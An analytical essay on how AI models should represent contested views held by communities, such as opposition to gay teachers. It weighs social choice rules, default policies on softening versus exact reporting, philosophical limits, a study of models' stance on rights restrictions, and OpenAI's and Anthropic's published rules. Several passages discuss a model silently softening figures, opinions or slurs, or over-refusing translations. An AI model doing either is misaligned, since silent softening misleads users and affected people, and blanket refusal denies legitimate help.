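Groups would conflict less if each had authority only over claims about its own beliefs and way of life. Group Y could then correct claims about how its members live, but it couldn't delete an accurate report of group X's opinion, even if Y finds that report demeaning. This rule settles who can change the facts in a portrayal, but not who has to read it.

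### Who counts as a member?

Before a group can control its portrayal, somebody has to decide who belongs to it. Suppose 100 people consider themselves members of community A, and 60 of them hold a contested view. If A's leaders don't recognise 25 of the 40 who reject it, 60 of the remaining 75 hold the view. The leaders have raised the figure from 60% to 80% by excluding most of the people who disagree, without anybody changing their mind.

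Kasher and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, treat membership as a social choice problem. Everybody in a society says who they think is a J, where J could be any group, and a rule turns these opinions into a list of members. They set five conditions:

- If everybody agrees about whether a person is a J, the rule follows them.
- Two people who have the same place in the pattern of opinions get the same result.
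- A person can't lose membership because somebody new considers them a member.
- If anybody considers themselves a J, the group can't be empty, and if anybody considers themselves not a J, it can't include everyone.
- Whether a person is a J depends only on what people think of that person and on who else is a J.

They proved that the only rule meeting all five conditions is that a J is anyone who considers themselves a J. *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who is a J?"* later showed that three of the conditions are enough to prove this.

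The result depends heavily on the fourth condition, which already gives some weight to people's opinions of themselves. An earlier rule proposed by Kasher doesn't satisfy this condition. It starts with the people whom everybody considers members, adds anyone whom at least one of them recognises, and repeats until nobody new qualifies. A dissenting congregation would be included if a single accepted member recognised it. But if the whole society can't agree on even one member, the group is empty, however many people consider themselves members.

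Kasher and Rubinstein also show that slightly different conditions lead to a dictator who decides everyone's membership, or to a small set of people who must all agree on who belongs together. They call their analysis a purely logical exercise and say it doesn't show that self-definition is right. Self-definition makes more sense for a political or religious community than for a profession, since claiming to be a surgeon doesn't make someone a surgeon. Self-definition also lets hostile outsiders join an online panel and vote on how a model portrays the community.

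*Group identification with (incomplete) preferences* discusses compromises between these rules called consent rules, which Samet and Schmeidler proposed in 2003. Under a consent rule, a person's view of their own membership stands only if enough other people agree. A pollster can usually go by self-definition and publish a second figure for members whom the community's institutions recognise. Giving members a veto over a portrayal calls for a stricter rule, because an impostor could do more damage with a veto than with a poll response.

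### When majority views contradict one another

A community can hold majority views that no sensible person could hold together. Suppose a religious community has three factions of equal size.

| | Scripture forbids same-sex marriage | The law should ban any marriage that scripture forbids | The law should ban same-sex marriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First faction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second faction | Yes | No | No |
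| Third faction | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every faction is consistent. The second rejects the conclusion because it wants to keep scripture out of the law, and the third because it reads scripture differently. But each of the two premises has majority support, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule, including majority voting, can always produce complete and consistent judgments if it accepts any consistent individual opinions, counts everybody equally and decides every statement in the same way.

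A coherent persona can represent one faction accurately but not the whole community, because the three majority views are inconsistent when combined. If the persona supports a ban, it speaks for the first faction and against two thirds of the community. If it drops one of the premises instead, it speaks for the second or third faction and misstates the majority's opinion on that premise.

A pollster can avoid the problem by reporting the three percentages separately, but readers may conclude that the members are muddled or hypocritical, even though none of them are. The pollster could prevent this by also reporting how many people hold each combination of views. Three personas, one for each faction, would show a class these combinations.

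### Proportional representation

Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should use social choice methods to decide which people give feedback, what kind of feedback they give and how to combine it. Proportional representation is one of the most promising methods for portraying communities, because it doesn't need a single winner. It usually aims to give any like-minded group with at least 1/*k* of the voters some representation among *k* seats, which is also the aim behind Stray and colleagues' rule for choosing sides. A panel of three personas can therefore include one for each faction.

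Researchers have also expressed this idea in terms of distance. They place people and possible representatives in a space where those who are more alike are closer together, then choose representatives so that every large enough cluster has some nearby. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies proportional representation when a model answers a question, whereas most earlier work combined preferences before the model's release. Applying it at this stage suits portrayals of communities because a developer could use a panel from community A for questions about A's beliefs and a wider panel for questions about public policy.

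The same paper describes a related method that Freedman proposed in 2026. A model generates several varied answers, and reward models representing different values vote on them. Because only one answer wins, the choice of voting rule matters again. In the example with 60 and 40 raters, a Borda count would still pick the softened answer, and Copeland's method would still pick the frank one.

Proportional representation works for panels and long answers, but some outputs can't be divided. A court, for example, needs one translation of a slur. If 60% of raters preferred the exact word and 40% a softer one, a model that varied its translation between trials in the same proportions would treat defendants arbitrarily. Proportional representation can also leave a small affected group without a seat, just as the group can be left out when developers choose the sides for maximum equal approval.

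*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) suggests acting only on the social preferences that can be clearly established. All 100 raters in the example prefer the softened answer to a refusal, so a model shouldn't refuse. They disagree about whether the frank answer is better than the softened one, so this approach leaves that choice open.

### Separate models for separate groups

Developers could avoid some of these votes by building a model for each group. The 60 raters would get a frank model and the 40 a softened one, so everyone would get their first choice. This works well for matters that affect only the users, such as how formal a chatbot is or which religious texts it quotes by default.

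Giving each community its own model works less well for contested views about other people. Dietrich and List show that rights and unanimous judgments are always compatible when each person's rights are logically unconnected to everything else the group decides. They compare this to people living on separate islands, and doubt that such people would need to make collective decisions. One community's model might tell its users that gay people shouldn't teach, and a gay teacher would have to work among those users with no say in the model.

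Separate models also shift the dispute from between groups to within them. A's members still have to decide who belongs to the group, who controls its model and whether the model mentions the 40% who reject the contested view. If the majority controls the model, that 40% may be worse off than with a general model.

A's model and its critics' model can differ in tone and in which arguments they put first, but both should give the same figure for how many of A's members hold the view.

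## Which default is defensible, and where fidelity should stop

Even developers who agree on the figures have to decide how a model words a contested view when the user hasn't said how to word it. Suppose 60% of community A's members think gay people should not teach, and some of them say so cruelly. A user asks only, "What does community A think about gay teachers?" The developer could have the model soften such views every time, state them exactly whenever asked, word them to suit the answer's purpose, or let the user choose and tell them about any change.

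### Softening every time

The argument for always softening runs like this:

1. Hostile descriptions hurt the people they describe and can make hostility seem normal.
2. A popular model repeats them to far more people than most speakers could reach.
3. The model often doesn't know why someone is asking or who else will read the answer.
4. A milder version costs little, because anyone who needs the exact words can find them elsewhere.
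5. The model should therefore give the milder version.

The weak point is the claim that a softened answer does little harm. People look elsewhere only if they know something is missing, and a softened answer looks complete. For example, the city council that saw 20% instead of 60% had no reason to check.

A defender of softening could reply that few people base a decision on a chatbot's answer. Suppose 1,000 people ask, and ten of them will act on the answer. If each exact answer does one unit of harm, and a softened answer does harm only when somebody acts on it, softening is better unless a misinformed decision does more than 100 units of harm. Dismissing a gay teacher's complaint of harassment could easily be that harmful, but the ratio is a guess. The calculation also assumes that believing something false about their neighbours does the other 990 people no harm.

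The developer could instead tell readers that the answer has been softened. This would fix much of what is wrong with the policy, but the developer would have to accept that readers should know about the change and be able to ask for the original.

### Exactness whenever somebody asks

The opposite policy has a simpler argument:

1. Someone who asks what a group thinks is asking for a fact about the group.
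2. A softened answer to that question is false.
3. The person relies on the answer, as a court relies on a witness, and usually can't check it.
4. The falsehood also hides from the affected group what others think of them.
5. The model should therefore be exact whenever somebody asks for a group's view.

On this argument, a softened portrayal is false testimony, but whether that is right depends on what the softening changed. A model that reports 20% when the true figure is 60% gives a false answer. So does one that turns opposition to gay teachers into "concerns about the curriculum", because it attributes to people an opinion they don't hold.

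Toning down the wording is a less clear case. If a member of A describes gay teachers with an obscene insult and the model writes that he strongly opposes them, the sentence is true. It omits the insult, but every summary leaves something out, and the omission misleads only readers who needed to know how he put it. A gay teacher deciding whether to take a job in the area may be one of them, since "strongly opposes" could describe a parent who would write to the school or one who would threaten the teacher at the gate.

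A summary that states what it left out isn't false. For example, "He used an insult for gay men" is accurate and tells most readers all they need to know. The charge of false testimony applies to personas only when the audience takes the performance as evidence about real people, as pupils do in a history lesson.

Some philosophers would object that software can't testify, because telling somebody something involves giving one's word and accepting blame if it is false. This objection mostly shifts responsibility to whoever presents the output as reliable, such as a pollster who publishes a model's figure or a company that sells translations to courts.

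The point about hiding things from the affected group is a stronger reason to give exact information than to reproduce exact speech. The gay teacher can learn most of what he needs from the percentage alone. Some gay people may prefer not to know even that, and they can avoid asking, but those who do want to know can't recover what a model has left out.

The policy's main weakness is that a campaigner can phrase a request for propaganda as a question about opinion. If he asks how 500 members of A would each explain their view, an exact answer gives him 500 posts ready to publish. A defender can reply that the campaigner wants material rather than a fact about A, so the argument doesn't apply to him. That seems correct, but it means giving up exactness "whenever somebody asks", because the model has to consider what the request is for.

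### Letting the purpose decide

A third policy starts from that consideration. It assumes that a contested view has different benefits and risks depending on whether a model reports it, performs it or relies on it when giving advice, and that a model can usually tell from the request which of these the user wants. The treatment would then vary:

- When the model reports, it states the view exactly, in the third person, with the share of people who hold it.
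- When it performs, it keeps the character's opinions exact, makes clear that this is a role, and corrects false claims outside the role.
- When it advises, it speaks for itself. It can explain A's view but doesn't adopt it.

Suppose a parent who belongs to community A asks a model whether to move her son out of a gay teacher's class. The model can accurately describe what A's leaders teach and how many members disagree. It can also include the fact that the teacher's sexuality is no evidence about how well he teaches. Including this doesn't soften A's view, because the parent asked for the model's advice rather than A's.

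Users can lie about their purpose. The pupil who wants taunts for a gay schoolmate may say they are for a story. The model can't verify that, but it can consider how he could use the output. A list of 30 taunts that mention the boy's name and haircut is much easier to use against him than a scene in which a bully taunts somebody and a friend intervenes.

This test will sometimes misjudge people, so the policy needs a rule for unclear cases. The safest rule seems to be to report in the third person, which informs an honest user but gives a dishonest one little to paste into a message. A user who wanted a performance can ask again and explain why.

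People can also reuse a model's answer for a different purpose. If a pupil posts one of the classroom chatbot's speeches online, the speech loses its on-screen label, so the text itself has to identify the speaker as a simulated character.

### Letting the user choose

The fourth policy relies on users knowing their own needs better than a developer does. A user who knowingly picks a softened answer hasn't been deceived. The model should therefore offer both versions and disclose any change it makes.

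Letting the user choose is incomplete as a default, because the model has to do something before the user chooses, and asking every time would be tiresome. Many people never change a setting, so they will get whichever version the developer selected in advance, and the developer still needs a reason for selecting it.

Users can also waive only their own interests. A user may accept an inaccurate account of community A for himself, but its members haven't agreed to let him repeat it to others. Similarly, when a teacher chooses an accurate portrayal of a segregationist, the pupils who have to listen to it haven't made that choice.

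Disclosure is only a partial defense. A notice keeps the people who see it from being misled by softened output, as long as it stays attached, but it does not protect a Black pupil who has to listen to an exact reproduction of a speech about why she belongs in another school.

The notice also needs to be specific. With a notice such as "The figures are unchanged, and two insults are summarised", readers know what to ask for. If they see only "some content may have been adjusted", they can't tell what is missing and may imagine something worse than the original. Developers could add a specific notice under any of the four policies.

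### The boundary of the reasonable

Any policy that lets a model represent a community's views faithfully needs a limit. The proposed limits differ in who sets them and in whether they prevent the model from voicing a view or only from endorsing it.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls calls people reasonable if they offer others fair terms of cooperation, keep to them, and accept that sincere people can disagree about religion and morality. A church can teach its members that same-sex marriage is wrong and still be reasonable in this sense. A demand that the law bar gay people from teaching is much harder to present as fair terms between equals.

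Rawls was asking which reasons can justify laws that bind everybody, so his test doesn't clearly support a developer who has a model state reasonable views exactly and leave out the rest. He expected citizens and officials to apply the test to their own arguments about basic political questions, and he left churches and universities free to discuss whatever they liked. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) also describes "conjecture", in which people argue from beliefs they don't share and are open about doing so, much as a model does when it uses a labelled persona.

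His boundary therefore limits only what a model endorses. It gives the model a reason not to recommend that a government ban gay teachers, but the model can still tell that government how many people want the ban.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls would restrict an intolerant sect's freedom only when tolerant people have good reason to think that their own security and free institutions are in danger. A defender of softening might quote his view that a just society has to keep unreasonable doctrines in check, but officials can't judge the danger if the figures hide how many people belong to the sect or agree with it.

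### Harm to people outside the conversation

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who says the same thing to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house. The difference lies in the circumstances, whether or not the speaker is sincere, so a limit based on harm can stop a model from voicing even a view it doesn't endorse.

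Under this limit, a model could translate a threatening leaflet for the police but couldn't write 500 unlabelled posts in the voice of A's members. Legislatures and courts decide what is illegal, such as speech that incites violence. Within the law, developers decide what a model may write, along with the schools, courts and companies that use their models.

Developers could stretch "harm" to cover almost anything. It is painful for a gay teacher to learn that 60% of their neighbours think gay people are unfit to teach, but the teacher may need to know. If that pain counted as harm, the limit would rule out the report. A more workable limit would depend on how many copies of the text there are, whether the people it describes have to read it, and whether its audience is likely to act on it. It would not count the distress of learning a true fact about what others think. The affected group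 would have to bear that distress, but hiding the figure wouldn't change their neighbours' minds.

### Human rights

Human rights law separates spreading hatred from reporting it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Danish courts convicted Jens Olaf Jersild, a television journalist, of helping to spread racist remarks because he had broadcast an interview with members of a racist youth group. Although the remarks themselves weren't protected speech, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1994 that Jersild's conviction violated his freedom of expression, partly because the programme as a whole didn't aim to promote racism.

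Courts drew that line after hearing arguments about a particular programme. A model that applied human rights by its own judgment would be much less consistent. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on scenarios in which a government restricts a right. In one scenario, people in shelters after a hurricane must wear wristbands that track their movements.

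GPT-4.1 wrote 144 scenarios, covering 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights at two levels of severity in three settings (ordinary times, civil unrest and a natural disaster). The team translated them from English into seven other languages, making 1,152 scenarios in all. Each model wrote a paragraph about each scenario, and GPT-4.1 rated the paragraph from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

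All the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than limits on political and civil rights. They also accepted restrictions more readily during natural disasters than during civil unrest. Most models were more accepting in Chinese and Hindi than in English, and GPT-3.5's average was 2.82 in Spanish but 4.6 in Hindi. If models like these were used to decide where fidelity should stop, two users could get different limits for the same act because they speak different languages.

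Samway and colleagues also told the models to speak as a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the two personas' average scores differed by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 without a persona and nearly 5 as the defender of government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 2.4 in the same role.

Samway and colleagues suggest that Claude's low score shows resistance to manipulation. But someone who asked for a faithful portrayal of an authoritarian would say Claude had softened the character, who rejects many of the government's restrictions. The scores don't distinguish a model that endorses a restriction from one that plays a character who does, so they can't show whether a model stops being faithful at the right point.

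People don't agree on where to draw the line either. Four graduate students rated 20 of the English scenarios, and their average ratings ranged from 2.10 to 3.60. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier. All its scenarios restricted the rights of "people" in general, never those of a minority, and it left out the Declaration's article on discrimination. A dispute about gay teachers would be harder for a model than one about wristbands because it would set the rights to religion and expression against the rights to equality and work.

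### Complicity

A model can also help someone do wrong without endorsing anything. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue that people are complicit in a wrong if they contribute to it and know, or should know, that they are, even if they don't want it to happen. How much blame they deserve depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible they are for their contribution, how much it contributes, and whether they share the wrongdoer's purpose.

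This is why a translator who only mentions the slurs in a leaflet can still be complicit if he knows a campaigner will use the translation to frighten immigrants.

A default has to serve people whose plans the developer doesn't know. Suppose 1,000 users ask for translations of hostile leaflets, and five intend to distribute them. The developer can't tell which five. Refusing everyone would also deny help to the other 995, some of whom may be immigrants trying to find out what a leaflet says about them. It makes more sense to respond to signs in the request that a user plans to distribute the leaflet, such as also asking for a catchier slogan and the names of local streets.

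Lepora and Goodin accept that complicity can sometimes be justified. They discuss aid workers in camps for Rwandan refugees, where people who had carried out the genocide controlled much of the aid. Workers who stayed may have been complicit but still right to stay, because of the refugees they helped. A developer could likewise accept that a few campaigners will misuse a translation service that many courts and refugees rely on.

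The same standard applies to softening. A developer who hides A's hostility from city councils, knowing that they rely on its figures, contributes to whatever the councils then fail to do. Under this limit, whoever contributes has to draw the line case by case. The limit can be a reason to have a model voice a view as well as a reason to prevent it.

### What each group could reasonably demand

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025), in *A matter of principle?*, offer a way to weigh these claims together. They argue that two common alignment targets, the user's intentions and the aim of being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when several parties have competing claims. They also argue that neither takes seriously the need to justify a system's behaviour to everyone it affects. They propose that developers align systems with principles that come from a fair process, so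 that people with different values could accept them. On this account, a model that does exactly what its user wants can still be misaligned if it treats someone else's claim unfairly.

We can roughly guess what such a process might produce by asking what each party could reasonably demand. A's members could demand that a model not attribute milder or harsher opinions to them than they hold, and that its answer include the 40% who reject the contested view. They couldn't reasonably demand that the model hide the other 60%, because other people have to live alongside them.

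Gay teachers could demand that a model not produce abuse of them unless a legitimate purpose requires it. They could also demand to be able to find out what their neighbours think. They would find it harder to justify demanding a false figure, even a comforting one. The person who asked could expect an honest answer and notice of any change, but not unlimited hostile text. Later readers could expect to know whether they are reading a report, a simulation or a softened version.

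An accurate portrayal, with any softening of the language disclosed, would satisfy nearly all of these demands. Performance is harder to settle, because a teacher can reasonably want a segregationist politician portrayed exactly when a pupil reasonably doesn't want to listen to him. A fair process might let the pupil read an annotated transcript instead, which would respect her objection without changing the politician's opinions.

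The fair process that Gabriel and Keeling recommend, though, would require a developer to involve believers, dissenting members and gay teachers, rather than work out their demands for them and risk getting them wrong. Some of A's members might reject the idea that gay people have an equal claim, and somebody would then have to decide whether that objection is reasonable. This approach therefore still faces the difficulty of drawing Rawls's boundary.

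### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's published rules combine purpose and user choice, with some fixed limits. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised its Model Spec around five values, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, so the rules give some weight to people outside the conversation.

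In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judges the new version of the Model Spec to be similar to an earlier one in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority essentially unchanged. OpenAI's earlier exception for translating text that a user supplies, and its earlier guidance on role-play, therefore probably still describe the company's approach.

That order of authority determines what a user can change. Nobody can override a root rule, but an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, and context alone can override a guideline. In OpenAI's example from the October 2025 version, a user's request for a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. When two root rules conflict, the model should "default to inaction". This is sensible for a dangerous request, but in a courtroom it could leave a statement untranslated.

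On contested topics, the model should be objective by default. Users and developers can explicitly request a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't act on a guess about what a user prefers, as 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, an article from Taiwan. Similarly, according to a passage on paternalism that Mowshowitz quotes, the model can help users reflect but shouldn't treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision they have already made. A model that softens a sermon because it expects the user to prefer a gentler one would come close to doing that.

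Pupils aged 13 to 17 get extra protection because, since December 2025, OpenAI has told its models to refuse violent immersive role-play with users of that age. A model could probably still play a courteous segregationist for them, but it might not be allowed to play one who describes and applauds the beating of protesters, even though such violence is part of the history. It could describe that violence in the third person instead.

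Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies less on specific rules than OpenAI's approach does. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Under the constitution, Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". The constitution's honesty standards apply to sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it plays a role a user has set up or explains what a religious teaching means to believers.

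Under the constitution, Claude should say so when it declines part of a task, and should not present a watered-down result as its best work. When translating, it could therefore refuse, but it could not quietly replace a slur with "he insulted him". On contested political topics, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its own opinions to itself. It should also be willing to make the strongest case for a position in terms its supporters would recognise, which is close to what Caplan's ideological Turing test measures.

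Both companies' rules therefore weigh against softening a text without saying so. OpenAI's exception for translation is more predictable, while Anthropic's principle about watered-down work covers tasks that nobody thought to list. Either kind of rule can still leave hard cases unresolved. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

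Neither document guarantees what a court or school will get. 林 reports that OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow the new rules. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI promised to be transparent about significant changes to its models' behaviour in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but only encouraged outside developers to do the same. A court that buys translations from another company using OpenAI's models would need to put the requirement in its contract.

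### The defaults applied to the three cases

The table shows what each policy would do for the pollster, the teacher and the court.

| Default | Survey of white evangelicals on same-sex marriage | Classroom segregationist | Witness statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soften every time | Shows more than 37% in support, or gives polite remarks about respecting every view | A politician who regrets the divisions of his time | "He insulted my neighbour and hit him." |
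| Be exact whenever asked | Gives 37%, and as many hostile simulated answers as the client requests | The politician argues as he did in life, without notes | The nearest English slur |
| Let the purpose decide | Gives 37% without simulating anybody, and simulates believers only if the client needs their wording | The same exact politician, with notes outside the role and a teacher present | The nearest slur, with a separate note if the match is poor |
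| Let the user choose, with disclosure | The client picks a version, and the results state any change | The teacher picks a version, and the pupils see a notice of any change | The court picks a version, and the record states any change |

Defaulting to exactness or to purpose produces the same figure for the survey and the same word in court. Defaulting to user choice does too, if the client and the court ask for that figure and that word. Softening produces a different result in all three cases because it assumes that a milder version does little harm. That assumption is most plausible in casual conversation and least plausible in court.

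In the survey, the most exact answer and the one that best serves the client's purpose differ only in how much hostile text they include. This difference comes from assuming that every request for a group's view is a request for a fact. A client who needs only a percentage gains nothing from hostile simulated answers, but a client who is testing a leaflet may.

In the classroom, exactness and purpose lead to the same treatment of the politician's opinions but not of the notes. Someone who cares only whether the portrayal is true has no reason to add them. The lesson's purpose is a reason to add them, because pupils are supposed to learn what was wrong with his arguments as well as what they were. User choice differs from both because it assumes that the teacher can decide for the pupils. This is partly right, since teachers decide many things for pupils, but a Black pupil's claim not to be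 insulted without a good reason doesn't depend on which setting her teacher picked.

If users could choose how a translation is worded, a court clerk could select a softened version for a trial. This would be wrong even with a notice that the translation had been softened, because the defendant and the victim are both entitled to the exact evidence.

Letting the purpose of a request decide seems the most defensible default, provided that it includes the disclosure that user choice requires. Users could still change the tone, or ask the model to summarise insults instead of repeating them, but the model could alter a figure or an opinion it attributes to real people only if the text itself disclosed the change. The policy's least certain assumption is that a model can recognise the purpose of a request, so when it can't tell, it should report the community's views as they are. A user who asks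 only what A thinks about gay teachers would then learn that 60% of members think gay people should not teach, that 40% reject this view, and that some opponents of gay teachers use insulting language, which the model can quote if the user needs it.
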